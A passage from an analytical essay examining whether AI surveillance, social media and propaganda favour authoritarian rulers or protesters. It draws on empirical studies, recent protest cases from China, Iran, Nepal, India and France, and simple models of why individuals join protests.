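China is a harder test because the government censors social media heavily. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) analyzed 13.2 billion microblog posts from 2009 to 2017. They measured communication between cities by how often people in one city shared posts from another, and used the network's rapid expansion to isolate its effect. They found that, despite the censorship, social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities. It also spread protest from one cause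 to another, for example from corruption to the environment, and made simultaneous protests in many cities much more likely.

Beraja and colleagues' evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest also comes from China, in overlapping years. Both findings can be true, since the police use facial recognition and the public uses social media. However, the studies of VK and Chinese social media come closer to measuring a net effect. Russian officials could use VK too, and Chinese censors were active throughout, so the estimates already include much of what rulers were doing with these networks.

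### Information about the government or about other people

A communication network could increase protest by spreading criticism of the government or by helping people who are already unhappy to act together. AI used as a cheap organizer mainly helps in the second way, so the case that it favors challengers is stronger if earlier technologies worked that way too.

The Russian evidence favors coordination as the explanation for VK's effect on protests. If VK had worked by turning people against the government, support for the government should have fallen where VK was popular. Enikolopov and colleagues found that it rose, if anything, both in elections and in a survey taken just before the protests. The correction made most of these estimates smaller without reversing them. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook also had fewer protests than cities with the same number of users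 on one network, although this was clear only in larger cities. Users of both networks were discussing the election fraud, so a lack of news cannot explain the difference. Coordination could explain it, since people find it easier to organize with others on the same network.

VK use had no visible relationship with protest until about a quarter of a city's population had joined, but a strong one above that. This comparison does not use the student numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If there is such a threshold, a tool that only committed activists adopt may do little to increase turnout.

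Using survey data from Africa, Manacorda and Tesei estimated that when the share of fellow citizens who protested rose by 10 percentage points, a person's own chance of protesting rose by about 6.5 points. People with phones seemed to respond more strongly both to a bad economy, which the researchers attribute to information, and to other people's participation, which they attribute to coordination. They call this evidence suggestive. The finding on participation also differs from the Hong Kong experiment, where news of higher expected turnout discouraged people from protesting.

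The Chinese case suggests that people can coordinate without anyone announcing a time and place. Qin and colleagues report that posts explicitly helping people organize protests barely circulated. In a 2021 draft, *Social Media and Protests in China*, they attributed social media's effect on protests partly to tacit coordination. A worker who reads about a strike in another city learns that people like him are willing to act, and perhaps that this is a good week to strike. They also described the effect as short-lived and mostly confined to similar events.

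All these technologies connected people to one another, which an AI assistant may not do. A million people could each get good private advice about protesting without learning that anyone else had asked. Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that personalized feeds may have a similar drawback. The older evidence therefore applies better to AI that translates or summarizes inside a shared network than to a chatbot that each person uses alone.

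### What activists have done with AI

Activists don't generally think they are winning this contest. Albert Cevallos helps run the AI program at the Center for Applied Nonviolent Actions and Strategies (CANVAS), which trains activists around the world. In *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (2025), he writes that autocrats have the upper hand because they have more money, data and computing power. He says activists often don't get the resources to counter a technology's misuse until a year or more after the technology becomes widely available. CANVAS's *Closing the Gap*, a fuller version of the same argument, adds that support for activists' digital security still lags after many years.

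Cevallos nevertheless thinks skill can make up for some of this disadvantage, because AI lets a small group do more work, faster. Challengers can remain much weaker than the ruler and still gain more from AI than he does. Ordinary chatbots may also shorten challengers' delay in adopting AI, since an activist can start using one without waiting for a grant, though training takes time.

In a CANVAS survey of activists and partners, 97.1 percent wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. This is good evidence of demand, at least among people who already work with an organization that offers training, but it does not show whether AI has helped them.

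Cevallos's examples mix AI with ordinary software. He lists the messaging app Signal, but its protection comes from encryption, which does not need AI. His clearer examples mostly involve publicity and evidence. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, a group of Latin American media organizations used two AI-generated newscasters to present reports, which kept journalists off the screen and safer from arrest. Human rights groups used AI to search satellite images and social media posts for evidence of war crimes in Syria.

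Chenoweth gives an example from Russia in 2018, when a group trained software to recognize how people normally move when putting a ballot into a box and to flag unusual movements in video from polling stations. People then checked the flagged clips and found hundreds of cases of ballot stuffing. Volunteers could not have reviewed all the video without AI, since it may have run to millions of hours.

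There is much less evidence that AI has helped movements to plan, negotiate or recruit. Chenoweth's proposals for such uses came out of discussions that began when a research assistant asked ChatGPT about them. Some of the proposals were later tested in a workshop with activists. Chenoweth says researchers urgently need a way to assess whether AI tools help or hinder movements.

### Nepal's vote on Discord

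The best-known recent case of online organizing relied mainly on chat software. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on the second. With no recognized leaders, protesters gathered on Discord, a chat service, where one server soon had more than 100,000 members.

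They debated who should lead an interim government and held a series of polls. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came out ahead. Protest representatives put her name forward in talks with the army, and she took office on September 12, with an election planned for the following March.

AI could have summarized or translated the debate, but the most important parts, a common meeting place and a visible vote, needed only chat and polling features. The case supports the view that easy communication can help a leaderless movement make a decision, but it is weaker evidence that AI can. It is also unclear whom the movement spoke for, since fewer than 8,000 people voted in the final poll, about half of them for Karki, and people living outside Nepal could take part.

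### Whether fast movements can last

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thinks that easy mobilization has a hidden drawback. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she contrasts recent protests with the American civil rights movement. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange transport, food and sound equipment without the internet. By the time the crowd arrived, they and their organizations had spent years working together and settling disagreements. A movement that fills a square within days of its first online post lacks that experience. When the government offers talks or changes its approach, the movement may have no accepted way to choose negotiators or new tactics. Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze and saw it in the 2013 protests over Gezi Park in Istanbul.

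Madagascar had a similar problem in 2025. Young people organized online against water and power cuts, and within three weeks an army unit had sided with them and the president had fled. But a colonel from that unit took power, and the protesters had no organization strong enough to insist on a government they had chosen.

Chenoweth's data partly fit this objection. Over the past 125 years, nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen especially fast in the last ten years, even though people now use nonviolent methods more than ever. That would fit if technology had made protests easier to start without making them easier to win. However, armed campaigns are also failing more often, and hasty online organizing probably doesn't explain that. Chenoweth's explanation is that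 governments have learned from one another how to divide movements and keep their security forces loyal.

AI could partly fix the weakness Tufekci describes. A new movement could use it to keep minutes, compare proposals, prepare for negotiations and find out which demands its members care about most. Chenoweth hopes that if software takes over routine work, organizers will have more time to deliberate.

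Challengers might use the time AI saves them to hold more protests. If Tufekci is right, some routine work is valuable because people do it together. Volunteers who spend a month arranging buses find out who keeps promises and whose judgment others trust. If AI arranges the buses, the movement gets its transport, but the volunteers may not learn any of this. This risk is probably greatest for new movements that use AI in place of an organization. A trade union that already has branches and elected officers has less to lose by handing its paperwork to AI.

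AI can give a movement only limited help in negotiations. Suppose a government offers to release prisoners if the strikes stop. AI can estimate how many members would accept and draft a reply within minutes. But the government still needs to believe that the strikers will go back to work if their representatives agree, and even a good summary of the strikers' opinions does not give anyone the authority to promise that.

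## The case that AI favors neither side by default

Some researchers doubt that AI will reliably help either rulers or challengers more. In their interview with Truex, Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts said they expect its effects to be similar to those of social media. Social media helped people coordinate, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 seemed to justify its reputation as a liberation technology, but Pan pointed out that it did not lead to democracy. Roberts added that activists sometimes used it to organize and governments sometimes used it to repress, and that the result depended on who used it better.

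In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that no one can know in advance which side AI will help, so it could still turn out to help the ruler in a particular country. They also argue that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, but they concede that governments have more resources than dissidents and often gain first from a new system. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether that lead lasts.

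### How each side adapts

Roberts calls the contest a game of cat and mouse. People learn what the government can see and change their behavior, and the government then looks for something else. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton 2023) describes one such sequence in Beijing. In October 2022, a lone protester on the city's Sitong Bridge hung banners that attacked COVID lockdowns and called on Xi Jinping to step down. Police quickly removed them, but people passed the slogans on through AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby iPhones. The Beijing police responded by mandating an update that limited open AirDrop reception to ten minutes at a time, and by making photocopy shops register their customers' real names. Six weeks later, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for.

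How well adaptation protects challengers depends on its speed. Suppose a government introduces a new surveillance tool every twelve months. If people need three months to learn how to avoid each one, they are exposed a quarter of the time. If they need nine months, they are exposed three quarters of the time. Cevallos estimates that activists often wait a year or more for help against a new technology, and at that pace they would be exposed all the time.

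People also cannot adapt retroactively. If a protester starts wearing a mask in March, better software may still identify him years later from pictures taken in January.

Rulers also struggle to keep up. Roberts described work by Eddie Yang, a researcher at Purdue University, on how censorship can weaken the software that censors use. The software learns to recognize sensitive posts from examples, but people who censor themselves write few such posts. When a crisis leads many people to speak openly at once, they use language that was rare in those examples.

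### More messages for the same readers

AI makes text and images almost free to produce, but people have no more time than before to look at them. Pan therefore worries less about AI propaganda than many of her colleagues do. She doubts that the persuasive effects researchers find in experiments would also occur in an election, where many parties would be using the same tools to compete for voters' attention.

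Her argument is weaker where the ruler can silence his competitors. Suppose people see 90 government posts for every 10 from challengers. If both sides produce ten times as much, the challengers keep their 10 percent share. But if censorship limits the challengers to doubling their output while the government's grows tenfold, the challengers' share falls to about 2 percent. Scarce attention limits what either side can achieve with more content, but it doesn't prevent censorship from shifting the balance between them.

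The ruler's officials also have limited attention. An AI system can read more messages than they can, but citizens and bots are using similar systems to write more. Pan said she had no idea whether sorting through the messages would become cheaper or more expensive.

### The panopticon bluff

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed the panopticon, a round prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. The inmates would behave because they could never tell whether he was watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments get a similar benefit from AI's reputation, because citizens who believe that software sees everything obey even where nobody is watching. They call this the "panopticon bluff".

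Suppose the police can track down 100 offenders a day, and 1,000 people a day break a rule. Each offender then runs a 10 percent risk of punishment. If most people believe the risk is 50 percent, many who would break the rule at 10 percent will obey it. Once they notice neighbors going unpunished, more of them break the rule. With 100,000 offenders a day, the same police can punish only 0.1 percent of them, so the actual risk falls along with the perceived risk. Control can then collapse as suddenly as in Kuran's account of revolution.

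The bluff can also survive. If people underestimate what the police can do, a wave of arrests will make them more afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite psychological research in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it. But that research is about relying on an algorithm's forecasts, which is very different from fearing the police who use them.

One of their main examples is also more ambiguous than they suggest. During the pandemic, China's Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red one could confine someone to their home. In 2022, depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest about money they could not withdraw from rural banks, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. The episode damaged trust in the system as a public health measure, but it also showed that officials were not bluffing about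 their power to stop particular people from traveling.

### China's White Paper protests

On November 24, 2022, a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi, in China's far west, killed at least ten people. Many believed the lockdown had trapped the victims. Vigils began the next day, and after a video of a student in Nanjing holding a blank sheet of paper spread online, crowds elsewhere copied her. Thornton reports protests in at least 39 cities that weekend, some of them calling for Xi and the Communist Party to step down.

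The anger had been building for months. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 2* (2023) counts 173 acts of dissent against pandemic rules between June 1 and December 5, including 48 in September and October and 89 in November. Yet the Party apparently did not see the November protests coming despite its surveillance (Pei, *China's zero-Covid mess*, 2022). Thornton's explanation helps show why surveillance was not enough. The government had imposed similar lockdowns, tests and quarantines across much of the country, so people who had never met shared the same complaint. They needed very little organization to act on it, so the police had few organizers to arrest in advance.

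On December 7 the government announced an end to most restrictions. The protests were probably not the main cause, although Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the decision as a retreat by a control system that had provoked the public. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, gives more weight to the Omicron variant, which was spreading despite the lockdowns, and to the cost of fighting it. Manufacturing had shrunk for four straight months, and local governments were running short of money. The leadership had already approved a modest relaxation on November 10. Pei concludes that the protests affected the timing and led the government to abandon the policy at once instead of gradually.

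The protesters helped win a large concession, though economic pressure was already pushing the government toward it. They did not remove the ruler, and the police later detained some of them.

### What a count of protests can show

The White Paper protests were exceptional, so a longer record is a better test. The American organization Freedom House has tracked dissent in China since June 2022, and its *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) reports 5,343 events in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, use the rising count to question how well digital control works. They observe that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests. Kevin Slaten, who co-wrote the paper, leads research for the China Dissent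 Monitor.

The Monitor can record only the protests it finds. Freedom House (2026) explains that its staff hurry to save social media posts before censors delete them. They checked 2,970 posts about protests that users published on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, from June to December 2025, and two thirds had disappeared. The project also uses machine learning to catch posts that its researchers miss. If such improvements raised the share of protests it finds from 25 to 36 percent, the count would rise by 44 percent with no change in the number of protests.

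*China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (Freedom House, 2026) records 846 events for April to June 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. The count for July to September was 948, a fall of 33 percent, according to a Taiwanese news report by 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！*. Freedom House thinks a censorship campaign that began in February explains much of the decline, and it preliminarily estimates that protest posts on Douyin fell by half. If the Monitor also found only half as large a share of protests as before, the 45 percent fall in the spring would conceal a rise of about 10 percent in the actual number of protests (0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1). But fewer protests would also produce fewer posts. Treating the 2025 increase as real and the 2026 decrease as a result of censorship therefore requires an independent measure of how many protests the Monitor misses.

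Part of the increase was probably real. Protests over unpaid wages rose by 60 percent in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, as the economy slowed, while the total number of protests in the last quarter of 2025 rose by only 8 percent. Better recording alone would probably have raised the counts for different kinds of protest more evenly.

Even a perfect count of protests would omit those that surveillance prevented. Suppose a recession doubles the number of groups with a reason to protest from 1,000 to 2,000, and new surveillance deters 30 percent of them. The number of protests still rises from 1,000 to 1,400, so the surveillance looks useless even though it prevented 600. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Beraja and colleagues compared weather and unrest to detect such missing protests, and they found some.

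Most of the recorded protests are also about wages, homes or land, and few participants are trying to remove the ruler. But a local dispute can become political. In August 2025, hundreds of people in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested against the official response to the bullying of a teenage girl. After the police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". A harsher crackdown and widespread online censorship followed. The police failed to prevent the protest and at first made it larger, but they still had enough force to suppress it.

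### Iran's uprising of January 2026

In Iran the challengers were trying to bring down the government. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Many women still went out with their hair uncovered. Anastasopoulos and Lian regard this as a failure of camera enforcement, visible even before January 2026, when millions protested across all 31 provinces in the largest demonstrations since 1979.

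The government cut off almost all internet access on January 8. A shutdown makes it harder for citizens to coordinate, but it also deprives the police of the messages and posts that surveillance software analyzes. A government confident that it could identify and stop the organizers online would have had less reason to order a shutdown.

The security forces then killed large numbers of protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The Iranian government put it at a little over 3,000, while HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. The toll remains disputed, and the shutdown made independent counting harder.

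Whichever of these figures is right, force decided the outcome. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the Iranian regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias rather than to technology. Foreign fighters probably have fewer relatives and friends in the crowd than local soldiers do, so they are less likely to refuse an order to shoot. Iran's experience doesn't show whether Amodei is right about automated weapons, because the government still depended on men willing to fire.

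The uprising is good evidence that millions of people will protest in a country with AI surveillance. It is weaker evidence about what such surveillance can do, because enforcing a dress code on half the population is a much larger task than watching a few thousand activists.

### Established autocracies and new ones

Carrozza and colleagues think AI may add little to an established autocracy and much more to a government that is still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building neighborhood committees, local police stations and networks of informants before it added AI. A government without such an apparatus can now get some of the same capabilities by buying a package of cameras and software. The researchers say Myanmar's military rulers have an obvious interest in such systems, but they also find interest in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia.

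The argument depends on AI being able to replace human watchers. If AI mainly makes existing watchers more effective, China should gain more than a country that has few of them, because people still have to act on the software's alerts. The evidence so far is mixed. Beraja and colleagues found a fall in police hiring, which suggests some replacement. But they also found a reduction in unrest in China, an established autocracy where AI should have added little if the argument is right. Carrozza and colleagues are still partway through their three-year project, so for now their distinction is a promising hypothesis.

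### What the answer depends on

The claim that AI's effect depends on circumstances is useful only if it identifies conditions that someone could check before an uprising. Pan suggested one such condition, the share of the population that a system of control harms. In her view, the public turned against the government in 2022 because lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a large part of the population. She doubts that surveillance would provoke a similar backlash if it harmed only a few people, especially if everyone else credited it with reducing street crime.

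When Truex brought up the anger that false alarms cause, Roberts suggested that more accurate surveillance would harm fewer innocent people and might therefore provoke less resistance. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms will always be numerous because dissidents are rare, but whether this holds depends on how the police use the software. If Roberts is right, better tools could make a ruler safer even after cruder ones had helped turn the public against him.

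## Can surveillance make joining a protest too costly for the individual?

Police cameras can deter people from joining a protest, even without any arrests, if people expect the police to identify and punish them. How well this works depends on why people protest, since most of them could stay home and still benefit from whatever the protest achieves.

### Why people join

The political scientist Mark Lichbach called this the rebel's dilemma. Lichbach (1994) sorted about two dozen ways of overcoming it into four groups. Market solutions change what a person gains or loses by joining, community solutions rely on shared beliefs, contract solutions rely on agreements among participants, and hierarchy solutions rely on someone with the authority to organize the others.

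Many of the selective incentives movements offer are modest. Econlib, an economics website, mentions medals, food and drink at revolutionary gatherings, camaraderie, and the esteem of people who share one's values. According to the AbeBooks description of Lichbach's *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), a problem with so many solutions can't be very hard for dissidents to overcome. That seems too optimistic if the police can interfere with many of the solutions at once.

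Surveillance threatens some of these rewards more than others. Police can trace a payment, read an agreement in a group chat and follow the leaders who would enforce it. They can do much less about the pleasure of singing in a crowd or the belief that going is right. Social pressure, whether admiration for going or reproach for staying home, works only if friends find out what someone did, and a photograph posted for them may also reach the police. A movement that tells its members to wear masks and post nothing protects them but gives up some of that pressure. Close friends can tell one another in person, so the pressure among them probably weakens least.

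### The difference between joining and staying home

Let B be everything a person gains only by joining, such as company, esteem and a clear conscience, minus his time and effort. Let p be the chance that the government punishes him if he joins, q the chance that it punishes him if he stays home, and F what the penalty would cost him. His effect on the outcome is usually too small to matter, as Olson and Tullock argued, so the formula omits it. Joining is worth B − pF and staying home is worth −qF, so he joins if

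B > (p − q)F.

Suppose the penalty for protesting is as bad as losing 10,000 dollars, and people who stay home are safe. If a protester has a 1 percent chance of being punished, the expected cost of joining is 100 dollars, which good company and a clear conscience may well outweigh. If cameras raise that chance to 30 percent, the expected cost is 3,000 dollars. But if the police also punish 10 percent of people who stay home, joining adds only 20 percentage points to a person's risk, and the expected cost of joining falls to 2,000 dollars.

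Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the difference between the chance of being punished for joining (p) and for staying home (q). If the police arrest people at random in a rebellious district, p equals q, and even a death sentence gives nobody a reason to stay home. If staying home is riskier, a harsher penalty pushes people into joining. For example, with a penalty equivalent to a 10,000-dollar loss, p at 10 percent and q at 15 percent, joining saves a person 500 dollars in expected punishment. Doubling the penalty raises the saving to 1,000 dollars.

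In *How “Free” is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher question standard theory's assumptions that people in civil wars have an incentive to free ride and that individuals take a special risk by joining. They argue that an insurgency tends to harm the public as well as those who take part. They begin with Primo Levi's account of trying to set up a partisan band in the Italian mountains. Some of the people who came to it were in search "merely of protection, a hiding place, a fire, a pair of shoes".

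A government that used to punish whole neighborhoods because it could not tell who had joined a protest might use facial recognition to identify the participants. This would harm fewer innocent people and deter protest more strongly.

The software could still make many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people protest in a city of a million, and the police punish 30 percent of them and, through false matches, 1 percent of everyone else. More than three quarters of the people punished stayed home (9,900 out of 12,900), yet joining raises a person's risk of punishment from 1 percent to 30 percent. These mistakes may reduce support for the government, but they barely weaken the deterrent.

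### Penalties that come later

On the day of a protest, the police can arrest only as many people as they have officers and vans for. If they can take 500, each person's risk of arrest is 5 percent in a crowd of 10,000 and 0.5 percent in a crowd of 100,000. Footage weakens this safety in numbers because the police can keep identifying people for months afterward. At 100 people a day, they would identify 36,500 in a year, more than a third of the crowd of 100,000.

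Courts and prisons would struggle to handle 100,000 protesters, but automated penalties could be imposed without either. Software that matched faces to a population register could in principle fine every protester, bar them from trains or send their names to employers. Officials in Henan did something similar on a small scale when they reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red. A guaranteed $100 fine has the same expected cost as a 1 percent risk of losing $10,000, and it leads to fewer dramatic arrests that could anger others. There seems to be little evidence on how protesters respond to automated penalties.

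Delay also has a drawback for the ruler, because a penalty due next year won't deter anyone who expects the government to fall this year. If there is a chance s that the government falls before it can punish anyone, the expected penalty drops from pF to (1 − s)pF. In the example above, if s is 50 percent, it drops from 3,000 dollars to 1,500. Delayed penalties should therefore work best against people with modest demands, who expect the same officials to be in power afterwards. In an uprising, a larger crowd makes success more likely, which lowers the expected penalty for being caught on camera.

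A secret penalty may not deter anyone. If a man loses his job and nobody tells him the protest was the reason, he and his friends won't learn to stay away from the next one. Using footage as evidence in court makes the reason clear, but it takes longer, and defendants may be able to challenge a mistaken identification if the judges are independent.

### Delhi and France in 2026

In June 2026, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, after the authorities threw out the results of the national medical entrance exam over a suspected leak. They called for the education minister to resign. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes AI-enabled cameras along the streets, a permanent surveillance tower, drones, and police photographers in the crowd. A police van with eight cameras compared faces with police databases in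 real time.

William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told the reporters that the police "made sure that we saw them". He also said he had seen officers detain students at a metro station after recognizing them from footage, sometimes by their bags or the style of their masks. If so, protesters could be identified even with their faces covered, and could still be detained after leaving the protest.

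Yet the protests lasted for weeks, and Tharien kept going. Heavy surveillance doesn't always prevent a large protest, but it may have made this one smaller. Reporters could miss that effect, because at a protest they mostly meet people who were willing to come. Police also used tear gas, pellet guns and electric shock devices, so it is hard to separate fear of the cameras from fear of injury. Kava and Karunakaran reported in July 2026 that India had no dedicated law on facial recognition, and that a petition had brought the surveillance at Jantar Mantar before the Delhi High Court. Without clear rules, students had to guess what the police might later do with their pictures.

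That autumn's student movement in France began outside a school in Créteil on September 21. By October 17, when the yellow vests joined in, the Interior Ministry counted 550,000 people in 110 marches. The opinion article *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026) lists spyware on organizers' phones, app takedowns, and cameras whose software scans crowds for violent events.

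Cameras that detect only violence should worry peaceful marchers less than facial recognition does. Spyware raises the risk mainly for organizers, who provide what Lichbach calls hierarchy. It may do less damage to a movement like France's Yellow Vests, which relied on an online map where visitors could mark roundabouts, toll booths and refineries.

Mushro also describes the case of Tsunami Democràtic, a Catalan movement that shut down Barcelona's airport in 2019. A terrorism investigation into the movement lasted nearly five years and ended with a procedural ruling, without a conviction. Being investigated for that long was probably a considerable penalty in itself.

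### Does expecting a crowd make people join?

Protesters are often safer in larger numbers, so many models assume that people become more willing to join when they expect a larger turnout. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption before Hong Kong's annual democracy march on July 1, 2016.

A week before the march, researchers emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to ask whether they planned to go, and what share of the others in the study they thought planned to go. A guess within two percentage points of the true share earned 10 Hong Kong dollars. In fact, 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students, and two weeks after it they asked who had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students from Hong Kong who completed all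 three surveys. The numbers of marchers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Student's first guess | Did not receive the figure | Received the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17 percent | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

Among students who had guessed too low, the figure raised their forecast of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and they became less likely to march. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered the forecast by about 9.5 points, and they became more likely to march. Overall, when a student expected one percentage point more of the others to march, the student's own chance of marching fell by about 0.55 points, which is consistent with protest decisions being strategic substitutes.

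Only 37 of the students marched, however, so the result depends on very few people. The effect on those who had guessed too low is only marginally significant, though the effect on the others is much clearer. The researchers also relied on students' own reports that they had marched, which they considered reliable because the police had made no arrests in the two weeks after the march. Students who expected the police to search footage for years might have answered less freely, or not marched at all.

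Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Some students may have felt they weren't needed at a march already large enough to show the movement's strength. Students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Going to a small march may also have been a better way to show friends their commitment. The researchers expect strategic complements to be more likely in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, and in countries where the police would crack down on a protest of any size. This fits Shadmehr's argument that modest aims encourage free riding.

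The payment for good guesses may have complicated the result. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, point out that a student who wanted the money should have reported the turnout he thought most likely. In the standard models, his decision depends instead on the average of all the turnouts he thinks possible. A student might think 14 percent is most likely but see some chance of a far larger turnout, so that his average is 27 percent. News of 17 percent would raise his most likely figure but lower his average. If he then stays home, he may be reacting to a smaller expected crowd, as strategic complements would predict.

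Canen and Chakraborty estimate that more than a third of the students could have changed their averages in the opposite direction from their reported guesses. But the objection seems weaker for students who had guessed too high. Their averages were probably also above 17 percent, so the news should have lowered both numbers, and these students still marched more often.

Later experiments in Germany had mixed results. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) followed 1,510 adults in the four largest cities around the climate strike of September 20, 2019. Expecting participation to be one percentage point higher reduced a person's own chance of taking part by 0.67 percentage points. Fear of a crackdown is unlikely to explain this in Germany. The researchers did not pay people for accurate guesses, so it is also unclear which kind of expectation they reported.

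Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, compared people who saw different turnout forecasts for far-right protests in Berlin and Erfurt and the left-wing counterprotests. When the forecast for their own side was high instead of low, right-wing supporters were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, but left-wing supporters were 5.8 points more likely. These results mostly measure intentions, since few people sent in a photograph of themselves at the protest in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt.

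Hager and colleagues think social motives best explain the difference. The left-wing supporters knew more people who protested, had been to more protests and enjoyed them more. A larger crowd therefore probably increased their private reward, B.

An AI tool that shows people how many others will come to a march could raise or lower turnout, depending partly on the march's aims. Organizers of a routine march might do better to announce how many more people they need.

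A forecast also affects the turnout it predicts. If a higher forecast lowers turnout, so that turnout in percent is 20 minus half the forecast, then a forecast of 20 percent produces turnout of 10 percent, and only a forecast of about 13.3 percent comes true. When people encourage one another to join, more than one forecast can come true. In Kuran's example, a forecast of no open opposition and a forecast of 80 percent would each come true if people believed it. Whoever controlled a forecasting tool that everyone trusted could choose between these outcomes, so rulers and challengers would both want to control it.

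### Fear and backlash

People can also respond to surveillance by protesting more quietly. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model people who choose how strongly to dissent, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the government punishes people in proportion to the offense. Let a be the level of dissent a person expresses, b his boldness, k the severity of punishment, and v the chance that the government notices even the mildest criticism. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the chance of detection is v + (1 − v)a. If the government tolerates no dissent at all, a person who would like to speak out fully chooses a to maximize

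ba − ka[v + (1 − v)a].

For boldness of 1 and severity of 2, his best level of criticism is about 0.19 when v is 20 percent, 0.08 when it is 40 percent, and zero when it is 50 percent. At 50 percent he stays silent, even though the government would still miss half of the mildest criticism.

A government in this model can always silence everyone if it watches closely enough and credibly threatens severe enough punishment. But punishing people also burdens the government. When simulated governments began with moderate policies and adjusted them step by step, early defiance could deter them from going further. Automated penalties would presumably reduce the burden of punishing people, so early defiance might do less to restrain a government that uses them.

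The clearest evidence of chilling effects comes from the internet. Daymude and colleagues cite a study in which visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell after the US National Security Agency's online surveillance became public in June 2013. Another found that Hong Kong users of Twitter deleted or restricted their accounts and removed old posts after a new national security law. That law also increased the penalties, so surveillance may not have been the main cause. Neither study measured street protest. Readers give up little by skipping an article, so surveillance may deter them more easily than committed marchers. The finding that facial recognition reduced some kinds of unrest in China is more relevant, but it doesn't show whether fear was the reason.

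Repression can also make people angry. If a crackdown increases the value of joining to someone by A, it deters him only if it raises (p − q)F by more than A. In the earlier example, raising p from 1 to 30 percent added 2,900 dollars to the expected cost, so the crackdown would make joining more attractive to anyone whose anger was worth more than that. Punishing bystanders makes backlash more likely because it raises q and probably A.

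But repression doesn't always provoke a backlash. Using protest data and a survey experiment from Russia, Tertytchnaya found that the authorities' refusal to authorize a protest made it harder for protesters to win public support. Refusing a permit arouses less sympathy for protesters than beating them does, perhaps because officials can do it without hurting anyone.

Repression may also change what people think of the activists. In the model of *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), the public doesn't know whether organized activists are good or bad, and the government openly represses bad ones more often than good ones. People who see repression therefore infer that the activists were bad, and they stay home. A government that plans to hide its repression targets good and bad activists alike. When the public hears nothing, it comes to think an organized opposition is less likely to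 exist.

Surveillance could make hidden repression easier by helping police identify organizers and threaten or detain them before they have a following. In Jiangyou, by contrast, the police cracked down in public, which at first made the protest larger.

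## Can rulers use propaganda to keep citizens from coordinating?

Propaganda can protect a ruler without changing anyone's opinion of him. If it exaggerates his strength, discontented citizens may expect a revolt to fail, which gives them a reason to stay home. Economists study this with global games, the type of model Shadmehr uses for protest.

### A revolt that could go either way

The regime's strength, θ (theta), is the share of citizens who must attack to bring it down. If θ is 0.3, the regime falls once 30 percent of citizens attack, for example by joining an uprising. A regime with θ of zero or less falls by itself, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone attacks. A citizen who attacks loses t whatever happens and gains 1 if the regime falls, so he ends up with 1 − t if it falls and −t if it survives. He gets zero if he stays home, so he attacks if he thinks the chance of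 success is at least t.

Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, points out that the temptation to free ride raises the cost t, as danger does, because t depends on how much more a participant gains from victory than someone who stayed home. If that difference is small enough, t reaches 1 or more and attacking never makes sense.

Suppose everyone knows the regime's strength, θ, exactly, and it lies between 0 and 1. If each citizen expects all the others to attack, he attacks too and the regime falls, but if each expects nobody to attack, he stays home and it survives. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only his own choice, so the regime's strength does not determine which one occurs.

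### How private doubts protect the ruler

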